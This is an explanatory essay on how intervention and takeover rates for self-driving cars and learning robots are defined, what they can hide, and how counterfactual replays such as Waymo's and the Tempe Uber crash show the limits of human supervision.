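Tomov and colleagues divided the miles their cars drove autonomously by the number of safety takeovers, those the driver made because the car was behaving unsafely. They measured this on the road after training, with each of the four planners fixed, so each result describes a particular piece of software. Every takeover counts once, regardless of how long it lasts.

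Dividing each planner's miles driven by its miles per takeover gives its number of takeovers. The best planner had 15 in 268.4 miles and the worst had 45 in 64.3, a difference too large to be due to chance. The other two were much closer. A planner that searched through possible manoeuvres had 15 takeovers in 115.8 miles, while a learned planner with a safety filter had 13 in 87.9. The search planner was therefore slightly ahead, at 7.68 miles per takeover against 6.76.

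Which of these two planners ranks higher depends on which takeovers are counted. For failures to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, the filtered planner did better, with one takeover in 87.9 miles, while the search planner had two, or one every 57.9 miles. For traffic lights, the search planner did better, with six takeovers, or one every 19.3 miles, against the filtered planner's seven, or one every 12.56 miles. A company reporting only one category could therefore put either planner first, and with so few takeovers, a single nervous driver could reverse the result.

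### Telling the operator when to step in

All these formulas take the operator's decisions as given, but some research teams decide in advance when the operator may intervene. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, trained robot arms on eight tasks, such as closing a bin and plugging in a USB connector. They found that correcting every minor mistake slowed training and made the policy too reliant on help. They therefore wrote a procedure for their operators:

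1. Take full control for the first three to five episodes and complete the task each time.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, don't intervene. Let it explore until time runs out.
3. If it goes badly off course twice at the same point, step in earlier in the next episode, where the error begins.
4. If it fails five episodes in a row, take full control of the next one from start to finish.

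Zhao and colleagues define their intervention ratio as the human's steps divided by all steps in an episode. Their procedure tells the operator to control every step at first, so the ratio starts at 100 per cent, and it then drops however good or bad the policy is. It can drop to zero even in an episode where the robot heads in a completely wrong direction, because the operator must hold back then. The published curves also average each episode with the nine before it, so the scripted takeovers can raise the curve until the fourteenth episode and make the fall look gradual.

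The procedure makes sense for its purpose, because the team had confined the gripper to a small region of space and could let the robot fail. Applying the same rules to every method also made the comparison fairer. The team measured success separately, counting an episode only if the robot finished without any help. But Motional's safety drivers had nearly the opposite instructions on public roads, where they stood ready to take over at once if the car drove unsafely. A robot arm swinging the wrong way would therefore produce no intervention, while a car drifting out of its lane would produce one immediately. Zhao and colleagues add that operators can't follow the procedure strictly in practice, so even a reader who knows the rules can't be sure how much of a particular curve they explain.

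Operators also differ in how much they intervene. Ai and colleagues had three people with different levels of experience train a robot to hang a mug on a rack. In the first round, two of them controlled the robot for about 16 per cent of the time and the third for 34.6 per cent. All three presumably began with the same policy, so most of this gap would reflect differences between the operators.

For this comparison, the team used yet another version of the rate, which pools all the frames recorded since the first round:

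$$C_r = \frac{H_1 + \dots + H_r}{L_1 + \dots + L_r}$$

where $H_j$ is the number of frames under human control in round $j$ and $L_j$ is the number of all frames recorded in that round. This version includes takeovers of any length. By the third round, the cumulative rates were 11.8, 19.9 and 14.7 per cent, so the operator who had begun at 34.6 per cent still looked the most interventionist. But a cumulative rate holds on to its early rounds. If the rounds were equally long, the three operators averaged about 9.7, 12.6 and 13.9 per cent over the last two rounds alone. On that reckoning, the operator with the highest cumulative rate had fallen below one of the others.

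### Handing takeovers to software

In *UniIntervene*, an automatic monitor makes many of the interventions. It estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task and adds up how far progress has fallen short of the expected pace over the last eight steps. If the total shortfall passes a threshold, the monitor overrides the policy and steers the robot towards a state from which earlier attempts went well. A person can still take over when something looks unsafe or unfamiliar.

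With the monitor, the intervention rate averaged 14.6 per cent over five tasks, compared with 34.3 per cent for HIL-SERL, an established method in which only people intervene. The final policies succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts with the monitor and 81 per cent with HIL-SERL. The paper's main evidence that the monitor saves human labour is that the intervention rate was 57 per cent lower.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the 14.6 per cent includes the monitor's own overrides. It calls the figure a human intervention rate and describes the monitor as taking over most interventions from people, which suggests that the overrides don't count. But its definition mentions only "intervention steps", without saying whose. If the figure includes the overrides, the learning policy needed correction, by a person or the monitor, on less than half as many steps as before. If it excludes them,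 the policy may have needed just as much correction as before. For example, if the monitor controlled a further 20 per cent of steps, a number invented for illustration, the policy would have been in control for 65.4 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 65.7 per cent under HIL-SERL.

The paper's other comparison is between HIL-SERL and failure-aware RL, a method that predicts failures and has its own recovery behaviour. Failure-aware RL had a human intervention rate of 24.6 per cent, compared with 34.3 per cent for HIL-SERL. Its success rate was 77 per cent, compared with 81 per cent, but each success rate comes from only 100 attempts, so chance could explain the difference. People intervened much less with failure-aware RL, yet the resulting policy was no better at the task.

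Software can also change which kinds of human takeover remain. The monitor reacts to a lack of progress, so it should handle many of the stalls that would otherwise have led an irritated operator to take over. It might not react to an arm that swings dangerously fast towards its target, because the arm is making good progress. A person would have to catch that, so the rate of human takeovers could fall while a larger share of them involved danger.

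### One log, five rates

An invented example shows how much the definitions can differ. A delivery robot moves one metre per step. It runs policies A and B for five episodes each, with the same operator and an automatic monitor that can also override the policy.

| Episodes | Policy | Steps per episode | Human takeovers per episode | Steps under human control per episode | Steps under monitor control per episode |
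|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | A | 100 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | B | 50 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | B | 300 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Each policy ran for 500 steps in total. The operator took over from policy A ten times, once because of danger, and from policy B four times, twice because of danger. The other takeovers ended stalls.

| Definition | Policy A | Policy B | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human takeovers per episode | 2.0 | 0.8 | B |
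| Human share of all steps, pooled | 10% | 8% | B |
| Human share of steps, averaged over episodes | 10% | 16% | A |
| Human or monitor share of all steps, pooled | 10% | 20% | A |
| Autonomous metres per safety takeover | 450 | 230 | A |

Supporters of policy B could truthfully say that it needs 60 per cent fewer takeovers, while supporters of policy A could say that theirs goes almost twice as far between dangerous moments. The two versions of the human share of steps use the same data and differ only in how much weight they give episode 10. That long episode counts for three-fifths of policy B's result when steps are pooled, but only one-fifth when the five episodes are averaged. If the operator had been following a rule like Zhao and colleagues' second one, the zero in episode 10 might mean only that the robot had gone so badly wrong that nobody was allowed to help.

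The log isn't enough to tell which policy would do more harm without an operator. Three safety takeovers are far too few to compare the policies, and even those depend on one operator's judgment of what is dangerous.

### What a report has to state

To make an intervention rate interpretable, a company or research team needs to state at least the following:

- what counts as an intervention, including any minimum length, the rule for merging takeovers close together, and who decides whether a takeover was "critical" or "required for safety";
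- whether the rate counts takeovers or time, what it divides by, and whether it pools steps or averages episodes;
- which version of the policy was running, and whether it was still in training;
- what instructions the supervisors had, how many supervisors there were, and how much their individual rates differed;
- how often software intervened, separately from people, and the settings that triggered it;
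- where and under what conditions the policy operated, with the raw number of events and the total distance or time.

*I3L* meets most of these conditions, and the mileages in Tomov and colleagues' paper let a reader work out the number of takeovers. A team could meet nearly all the conditions by publishing its log, with a row for each episode and each takeover, alongside the supervisors' instructions. Readers could calculate all five rates from that log, which can't be reconstructed from a rate.

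## How often does an intervention prevent harm?

Even a complete log of takeovers doesn't show what would have happened without them. A driver who brakes for a cyclist never learns whether the car was about to brake anyway. Some takeovers prevent a crash and many don't, so estimating a policy's unsupervised risk from its intervention rate requires knowing roughly what fraction of takeovers prevented one.

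### Three numbers behind the rate

The equation $H = I - U + M$ also works with rates in place of counts. Dividing by distance and rearranging gives

$$I = d\,h + f$$

where $I$ is now the intervention rate, $h$ is the rate of situations in which the policy alone would cause harm, $d$ is the share of those situations that the supervisor catches in time, and $f$ is the rate of unneeded interventions. The product $dh$ is the rate of takeovers that prevent harm.

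In an invented example, two policies drive under supervision, with these results per 10,000 miles:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in which the policy alone would cause harm, $h$ | 1 | 3 |
| Share the supervisor catches, $d$ | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Takeovers that prevent harm, $dh$ | 0.99 | 2.4 |
| Unneeded takeovers, $f$ | 9 | 1 |
| Intervention rate, $I$ | 9.99 | 3.4 |

Suppose a supervisor takes over from policy A once every 1,000 miles and from policy B once every 2,900 miles. About one in ten takeovers from policy A prevents harm, compared with seven in ten for policy B. Without a supervisor, policy B would therefore cause about 2.4 times as many harmful events per mile as policy A, even though its intervention rate makes it look about three times as safe.

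Let $I$ be the intervention rate, $p$ the share of interventions that prevent harm, and $d$ the share of hazards that the supervisor catches, where a hazard is a situation that would lead to harm without intervention. The hazard rate is then $h = pI/d$. When $I$ halves, $h$ halves only if $p/d$ stays the same. $p$ falls if the supervisor becomes more nervous and takes over at the slightest doubt, and $d$ falls if the supervisor becomes less attentive. Researchers can estimate $p$ by studying the takeovers, but estimating $d$ requires other evidence because takeover logs don't record missed hazards.

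These numbers also depend on what counts as harm. In Koopman's example, without the takeover, the car would have passed one inch from a pedestrian. If only physical contact counts as harm, that takeover belongs in $f$.

### Takeovers for comfort

Ordinary drivers often take over when nothing is wrong. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) had 17 people use a driver-assistance function on their daily commutes and note the reason for each takeover. The function controlled only the car's speed, slowing for bends and lower speed limits with the help of a map. Some drivers stepped in because the car had misread something or had reached a situation it couldn't handle. But most takeovers had nothing to do with traffic and happened because the driver wanted a different speed in a curve, in a turn or where the speed limit changed.

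One driver pressed the accelerator four times in a row as the car slowed for two successive lower speed limits. The driver noted that it would have been better to slow down later and more smoothly. These interventions add four to both $I$ and $f$ and leave $h$ unchanged.

A follow-up study, *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio et al., 2026), had 43 people drive the same simulated route several times. After each drive, the software moved the car's speed along the route roughly halfway towards the speed the driver had chosen with the pedals. Interventions became significantly less frequent, and the drivers were more satisfied. The route contained no situation that the driving function couldn't handle, so the lower rate reflected a better match with the drivers' taste. If anything, a car that has learned to slow down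 later for a lower speed limit has a slightly smaller safety margin.

Professional test drivers sometimes take over for reasons other than danger. Waymo (2016) told the DMV that its drivers also did so to make the ride more comfortable or to keep traffic flowing.

### How to replay a takeover

To find out which takeovers prevented a crash, engineers can use counterfactual simulation, which replays the moment without the human. Schwall and colleagues describe how Waymo did this for its 2019 driving around Phoenix:

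1. Start the simulation with the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. Give the driving software the recorded sensor data and let it continue for a few seconds.
2. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. If it doesn't, record no contact.
3. If it does, replace the other road user's recorded movements with those of a model of human collision avoidance. After a reaction time, the modelled person brakes or swerves within human limits. Waymo has separate models for groups such as heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians.
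4. If the two still collide, grade the severity from what the car hits or what hits it, and from the speed and angle of impact.

Modelling other people's reactions prevents false alarms. Suppose a Waymo car starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. In a simulation without the takeover, the Waymo car keeps slowing, and the car behind, which repeats its recorded motion, drives straight through it. A real driver would probably have seen the brake lights and slowed down.

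Waymo ran these simulations with the software that was in the car at the time. The company had used the 2019 takeovers to improve later versions, so testing those versions on the same events would have made the policy look better than it had been.

### What Waymo's replays found

Waymo counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones in 6.1 million miles. Two of the 29 were real contacts that happened after a takeover and would have been somewhat worse without it, so Waymo classed them by their simulated outcome. In the other 27, the operator avoided contact.

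Schwall and colleagues add that more than 99.9 per cent of disengagements led to no simulated contact. They don't give the total number of disengagements, but these figures imply a minimum. If the 29 simulated contacts came from fewer than one in 1,000 disengagements, then the total $N$ satisfies

$$N > \frac{29}{0.001} = 29{,}000$$

or at least one disengagement every 210 miles. Per 10,000 miles, that makes $I$ at least 47, while $dh$, the rate of takeovers that avoided a contact, was about 0.04. Almost all of $I$ was therefore $f$. This doesn't mean that the operators were jumpy, because Waymo counted every occasion on which autonomous mode went off, for whatever reason, and only a tiny fraction had to do with safety.

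For nearly the same period, The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California* lists 110 disengagements for Waymo in 1,454,137 miles in that state, or one every 13,219 miles. On these numbers, Waymo's cars in Phoenix disengaged more than 60 times as often as those in California. Much of this gap must come from the definitions, since California's rule left out routine disengagements. The driving also differed. Waymo said at the time that its work in California was mostly engineering development, while its production software was already carrying passengers in Phoenix.

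At the Californian rate, 6.1 million miles would have produced about 460 disengagements, and 29 simulated contacts would be about one in 16 of those. This is only a rough guide because the places and software differ so much, but it suggests that most disengagements would not have ended in contact, even under a much narrower definition of disengagement.

The operators prevented some kinds of contact far better than others. Another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo car in 14 of the 18 actual contacts, but only two of the 29 simulated contacts were rear-end collisions. Angled collisions, which typically happen at junctions, accounted for one actual contact and 14 simulated ones. An operator can brake early for a lorry that is about to run a stop sign, but can do little about a driver coming up from behind.

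When operators were on board, their takeovers prevented 27 of the 46 contacts that would otherwise have occurred. That puts $d$ at about 0.59 for contacts of any severity, if the simulations found every contact that the operators avoided. Most of the other 19 contacts were bumps from behind, so the remaining 41 per cent is not a measure of how often the operators were inattentive. The value of $d$ varies between types of crash, which a single figure does not show.

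Very few disengagements prevented a contact, but the contacts they prevented tended to be worse than the ones that happened. Thirteen of the 29 simulated contacts had at least a 10 per cent chance of injuring someone, compared with four of the 18 actual contacts.

None of the 47 contacts looked likely to cause severe injury, but the true rate of contacts that severe could be as high as about one every two million miles. This figure is the usual 95 per cent upper bound, three divided by the distance driven. Schwall and colleagues say the mileage is too small for meaningful conclusions about severe crashes.

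An intervention can also prevent harm without correcting a fault in the policy. In nearly all 47 events, another road user had broken a rule or driven badly. In one simulation, a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign, and the Waymo software braked hard, from 44 to 31 miles an hour, before the collision. Four other simulated contacts involved drivers who tried to pass the Waymo car on the right while it was signalling and slowing for a right turn. The operator prevented a crash in each case by taking over, but an ordinary human driver in the same position might have crashed too. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving and gave them no task other than monitoring the car.

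### Google's earlier count

Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, had published a smaller count of the same kind. Robohub's *Google's detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016) quotes Chris Urmson, the project's engineering head, on 13 "simulated contacts" during the first Californian reporting period. Two were with traffic cones, and another driver's recklessness caused three. Google's drivers had taken over for safety 69 times in that period, so about one takeover in five avoided a contact.

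Eight of the 13 came from about 53,000 miles in the last months of 2014, and only five from about 370,000 miles in 2015. In late 2014, Google's drivers were taking over about once every 3,398 miles, which implies about 16 takeovers in that part of the period and leaves about 53 for 2015. With those estimates, it is possible to fill in most of the identity for both years:

| Per 10,000 miles | Late 2014 | 2015 |
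|---|---|---|
| Takeovers for safety, $I$ | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Takeovers that avoided a simulated contact, $dh$ | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| Other takeovers, $f$ | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The takeover rate roughly halved, while the rate of simulated contacts fell by a factor of eleven. The intervention rate understated the improvement here because the drivers' caution hardly changed as the car got better. Half the takeovers in late 2014 avoided a contact, but only about one in ten did in 2015.

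The factor of eleven is imprecise because it is based on 13 events, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce such an uneven split. The difference may also reflect easier roads in 2015 or drivers missing more hazards. Even so, these numbers are much more informative about the policy than the takeover rate, because they separate the takeovers that mattered from the rest.

### What a replay can get wrong

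A replay relies on a prediction of what other people would have done, and that prediction may be wrong. In one of Waymo's events, a car was coming the wrong way down the lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 miles an hour. Waymo had assumed from the other car's behaviour that its driver was badly impaired or tired and wouldn't react. If the driver had swerved at the last moment, there might have been no collision.

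Waymo's models were also deterministic, so each situation produced a single response. Real reaction times vary, and crashes tend to happen when someone is unusually slow. Suppose that ten takeovers each prevented a one-in-ten chance of a crash. A model with a typical driver in the other car might find no crash in any of the ten replays, although on average the takeovers prevented one. A better estimate would add up the chances:

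$$\text{expected contacts avoided} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the chance that takeover $i$ prevented a contact. With so many disengagements, small chances can add up. If each of 29,000 apparently harmless disengagements had carried a one-in-1,000 chance of contact, they would have added about 29 contacts and doubled Waymo's simulated total. The real chance must have been far lower for most of them, since most were routine, but a single yes or no for each replay can't settle the question.

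Better tools for judging whether an intervention prevented harm already existed. Waymo's 2016 report describes a simulator that could create thousands of variations on one event, with the cars and people moving at different times, speeds and angles. Schwall and colleagues chose a single response for simplicity and transparency, and suggest that using probabilities could improve the method.

The overlap check can also introduce errors by missing crashes that a takeover prevented. Waymo modelled other people's reactions only when the simulated car overlapped with somebody's recorded path. Suppose the operator swerves and a startled van driver stops short. Without the takeover, the van might have kept going and hit the car. In the replay, however, the van still stops as recorded, so the simulated car passes without touching it and the takeover would count as unneeded.

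The replays last only a few seconds, so they miss dangerous situations that take longer to develop. They also stop at the first impact, so if one car pushes another into a third, the severity grade covers only the first collision. Schwall and colleagues argue that this rarely matters, because in 99 per cent of vehicle-to-vehicle collisions in the police records they used, no later collision was worse than the first.

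A newer approach uses driving world models, which are neural networks that generate video of how a traffic scene might continue. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) tests whether they can generate what a car's front camera would have recorded if the car had, say, braked earlier. The test covers short periods in which everyone else follows a predetermined course. This lets researchers check the answer by replaying the same scene with the new action. It also removes the hardest part of judging a takeover, which is working out how other people would have reacted if the car had acted differently.

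### Takeovers in ordinary cars

Waymo's operators were professionals in one company's cars. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a collection of 16,446 takeovers from Level 2 driver assistance by 364 ordinary drivers in 99 car models. Each takeover has a 20-second video centred on the moment the assistance switched off, along with data on speed, steering, pedals and the vehicle ahead. About two-thirds of the takeovers were from factory-fitted systems, and the rest were from openpilot, an open-source driving system.

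Wang and Zhou wanted to study how drivers respond while following a lane or another vehicle, so they first removed takeovers with another obvious purpose. Their labels divide the full set as follows:

| What was happening | Takeovers |
|---|---|
| Turning | 4,192 |
| Stopping for a red light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 |
| Something unusual or unclear | 254 |
| Continuing in lane or following a vehicle | 6,329 |

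After manual review, 6,206 of the last group remained. About 60 per cent of all takeovers were for planned manoeuvres, so a raw takeover rate for these cars would largely measure how often people turn, change lanes and meet red lights.

Planned takeovers can still be necessary, though. If a car can't recognise a red light, it might enter the junction and hit someone unless the driver stops it. Removing these takeovers makes sense for studying drivers, but it would badly understate the risk of letting such a car drive unsupervised. The sorting also involved judgement. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79 per cent of the time.

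Wang and Zhou also looked for dangerous cases. From 5,781 takeovers at more than about 11 kilometres an hour, they selected those with at least one warning sign, such as braking harder than 5 metres per second squared or a time to collision below two seconds. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The team then reviewed 749 cases by hand and labelled what was going on, sometimes with more than one label:

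| Situation | Cases | Share of the 749 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead | 323 | 43.1% |
| Sharp bend | 122 | 16.3% |
| Large or very close vehicle alongside | 107 | 14.3% |
| Another vehicle cutting in | 82 | 10.9% |
| Changing road layout | 69 | 9.2% |
| Faint lane markings | 58 | 7.7% |

The way the 749 takeovers were selected doesn't show that they prevented crashes, so they don't support an estimate of about 13 per cent for $p$. Several of the warning signs used to select them pick out the most extreme 2 per cent of cases by definition, so they would flag some takeovers even in a perfectly safe fleet. Most of the signs also come from the seconds after the takeover, when the human was driving, so a driver who panics over nothing and yanks the wheel could create a "safety-critical" case. Wang and Zhou say that their data don't establish what would have happened if the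 assistance had stayed on.

The data show that a takeover doesn't immediately end a dangerous situation. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. The drivers didn't necessarily make things worse, because brakes take time to act and the gap keeps shrinking until the two speeds match. But a supervisor can respond to a hazard too late, so a logged takeover doesn't prove that the supervisor responded in time.

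Some of these drivers may have stepped in because the car braked later than they would have, whether or not it would have stopped in time. Wang and Zhou fitted a model to how people braked after taking over, and used it to predict how quickly a human driver would have been closing on the vehicle ahead just before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than the model predicted. The effect was modest, and adding this difference to other measures of speed and distance barely improved the prediction of takeovers.

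### Takeovers out of impatience

People supervising robots often step in for a reason that has even less to do with danger. The eight people in the Q-OIL study tended to take over when the robot's progress had stalled, not after a single bad action. Teegavarapu and colleagues based this on 24 training runs, or about 200,000 time steps. They used a separately trained reference policy to estimate the value $V^*(s_t)$ of each state $s_t$, which is higher the closer the robot is to finishing the task. Progress over the last $k$ steps is then

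$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$$

This difference is small or negative when the robot stalls. The team tested whether simple rules could predict takeovers in data they had set aside. A rule based on stalled progress identified 61 per cent of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on bad individual actions. But only 17.5 per cent of the stalled-progress rule's predictions were right, compared with 11.4 per cent for the other rule and 8.4 per cent for random guessing. Impatience explains the timing of takeovers better than single mistakes do, but leaves much of it unexplained.

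Human corrections didn't always help. In 30 per cent of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from completing the task than when the person took over. The human's individual actions were better than the robot's in 52 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the participant. A takeover therefore isn't even good evidence that the policy was about to do something worse than the human.

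How far this finding applies to dangerous machines is unclear. Participants were supposed to take over when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress, so the finding may partly reflect their instructions. The simulated arm couldn't hurt anyone, and the value $V^*$ measures only how close the task is to completion, so an arm that swung violently towards its target would score well. A person standing next to a real arm might well react to the swing before worrying about progress. But the study shows that people can take over many times, at a rate that falls as the robot learns, while $h$ stays at zero.

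### What a takeover is evidence of

A takeover on its own is evidence that the supervisor didn't want the policy to continue. The supervisor may have seen danger, but may also have preferred a different speed, known that the system couldn't make a turn, or waited too long for a stuck gripper. A takeover is evidence of prevented harm only if someone examines what would have happened without it, and even then the answer depends on assumptions about how other people would have acted.

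Engineers can learn from a takeover without knowing whether it prevented harm. A car that drifts out of its lane has the same fault whether the next lane is empty or full, and whether it hits anything is a matter of luck. Suppose a fault shows up once every 10,000 miles and leads to contact one time in 100. In a million miles, engineers can expect the fault to show up 100 times but cause only one contact, so near misses give them far more chances to notice and fix it.

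Waymo checks each disengagement for near misses as well as collisions. If the replay shows that the software could have done better, engineers use the event to develop and test a change. Waymo then adds it to a library of scenarios for testing future versions. In ADAS-TO, 97 of the 323 cases of rapid closing had a vehicle ahead that was plainly visible on video but missing, late or wrong in the car's logged data. The recordings don't show which component was at fault, but engineers can use these cases to look for faults even if every car would have stopped in time without the takeover.

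Counting near misses doesn't give the unsupervised risk, because some faults are more likely than others to turn a near miss into a crash. A car may stop too far from the kerb thousands of times without hurting anyone, but one that fails to see a stationary lorry may crash within the first few times. Fixing the most frequent cause of takeovers could therefore greatly lower the intervention rate while barely reducing the risk. Records of takeovers also omit the dangerous moments in which nobody took over.

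## What can a lack of interventions hide?

When a supervisor misses a dangerous action, the log records no takeover, just as when the policy drives well. A crash would reveal the miss, but most missed hazards don't lead to one. For example, a car may run a red light when there is no other traffic at the junction.

In an invented example, one dangerous action in 100 leads to a crash if nobody intervenes. A company tests a car for 100,000 miles before a software update and 100,000 miles after it:

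| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions by the policy | 100 | 50 |
| Share the supervisor catches | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Takeovers that stop a dangerous action | 90 | 20 |
| Missed hazards | 10 | 30 |
| Expected crashes under supervision | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Expected crashes with no supervisor | 1 | 0.5 |

The update made the policy twice as safe, but takeovers fell by a factor of 4.5 because the policy made errors less often and the supervisor caught a smaller share of them. Testing became three times as dangerous, but the second test still has about a 74 per cent chance of ending without a crash. If the policy had not improved at all, takeovers would still have fallen from 90 to 40 because the supervisor was less attentive.

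### Four ways to miss a hazard

A supervisor can't see some dangers. A test driver can see a pedestrian but usually can't see whether the software has recognised them. A car that is about to brake and a car that is about to hit someone look the same until braking should begin.

Some failures develop too fast for a test driver to intervene in time. At 45 miles an hour, a car travels about 17 metres in the 0.84 seconds that Google's test drivers took on average to respond, and it needs more distance to stop.

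A supervisor's attention also lapses, either because they look away or because they stop taking in what is in front of them. As their trust in the policy grows, they may also see a problem and wait, expecting the policy to deal with it. People learn to wait because it is often the right choice.

The share of hazards caught, $d$, is then a product of four probabilities:

$$d = p_{\text{visible}} \times p_{\text{attending}} \times p_{\text{acting}} \times p_{\text{in time}}$$

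Each is conditional on the ones before it. If all four are 0.9, the supervisor catches only 66 per cent of hazards.

A better policy can lower several of these at once, because it gives the supervisor less to do and more reason to trust it. The remaining errors may also be harder to see, since engineers learn from takeovers and tend to fix the faults that supervisors catch. Suppose a policy makes 100 obvious errors, of which supervisors catch 95 per cent, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 10 per cent. Overall they catch 87 per cent. Once engineers have fixed all the obvious errors, the same supervisors catch only 10 per cent of those that remain, even if they are as alert as before.

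Research on attention supports the first part of this explanation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed this research in its crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report describes automation complacency, a decline in performance when people monitor a machine inadequately. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial monitoring and air traffic control. People are also worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

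Test drivers have described the same thing. In Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), people who supervised Uber's self-driving cars said it was easier to concentrate in the early days, when the cars made frequent, dramatic mistakes. In 2013, Google had its own employees supervise its self-driving cars on their commutes. They typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept on the highway, and Google ended the experiment within weeks.

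### How experience changes the moment of takeover

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 27 people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. Each person could intervene once in each system by giving the robot a point to drive to. The robot's movements were pre-recorded, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. The researchers built a failure into each run, such as getting stuck in a narrow tunnel, and compared the time of each intervention with the moment when the robot had been stuck for 10 seconds.

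The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, while experienced participants gave the robot time to recover. The reported p-value of 0.006 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the analysis appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four.

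The experienced participants' patience seems to have helped. The robot explored more ground after they intervened than after novices did, and the novices' help was not significantly better than leaving the robot alone. Each person had only one intervention per run, so the study didn't measure intervention rates. But if experienced people wait longer, some of the robot's difficulties will resolve before they step in, and the log will contain fewer takeovers of the same policy. Waiting does little harm in a simulated tunnel, but a car at 45 miles an hour would travel 200 to 400 metres in the 10 to 20 seconds that one participant allowed a stuck robot.

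In the third run, the robot kept moving but chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The mistake wasted time without endangering anyone, but it suggests that people easily overlook errors when a robot seems to be working normally. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their skill. Among the 19 who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10 and experienced participants 6.8. Most of the 27 participants preferred the robot to ask for help, but a robot can only ask about problems it detects.

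### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for 19 minutes with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
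| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The lidar, a laser scanner, detected an unknown object, which the software assumed was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle and soon predicted that it would continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The software classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
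| 1.2 | The software classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the wheel, which switched off autonomous mode |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing. Its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside marked crosswalks, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them and trained for them.

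Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it relied on the operator, who got no alert when the delay began. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off in autonomous mode, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements.

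Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction then, and her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. The last glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

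Vasquez's longest glance away, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road on the previous lap. Nothing happened, so the takeover record doesn't show it. The record contains one event, about 19 minutes before the crash, when the system alerted her that it was disengaging and she took control three seconds later. She could respond to an alert, but she was not watching for problems that didn't trigger one.

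BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* reported that in March 2017 the cars needed about one intervention every 0.67 miles on one Arizona route and every 1.3 miles on another. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, wrote that by early 2018 they were struggling to meet a goal of 13 miles per intervention. Waymo had reported more than 5,500 miles per intervention in California. Definitions and roads differed, but Uber's figures were still reasonable evidence that its technology was immature.

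A low takeover rate therefore didn't conceal the danger in Tempe. But the crash does show that an operator's attention can lapse long before a policy becomes good. Thirteen miles is a little more than one lap of the 11.2-mile test route, which Vasquez had completed 73 times. An operator could easily go 20 minutes without having to do anything, even in a car with one of the worst takeover rates in the industry.

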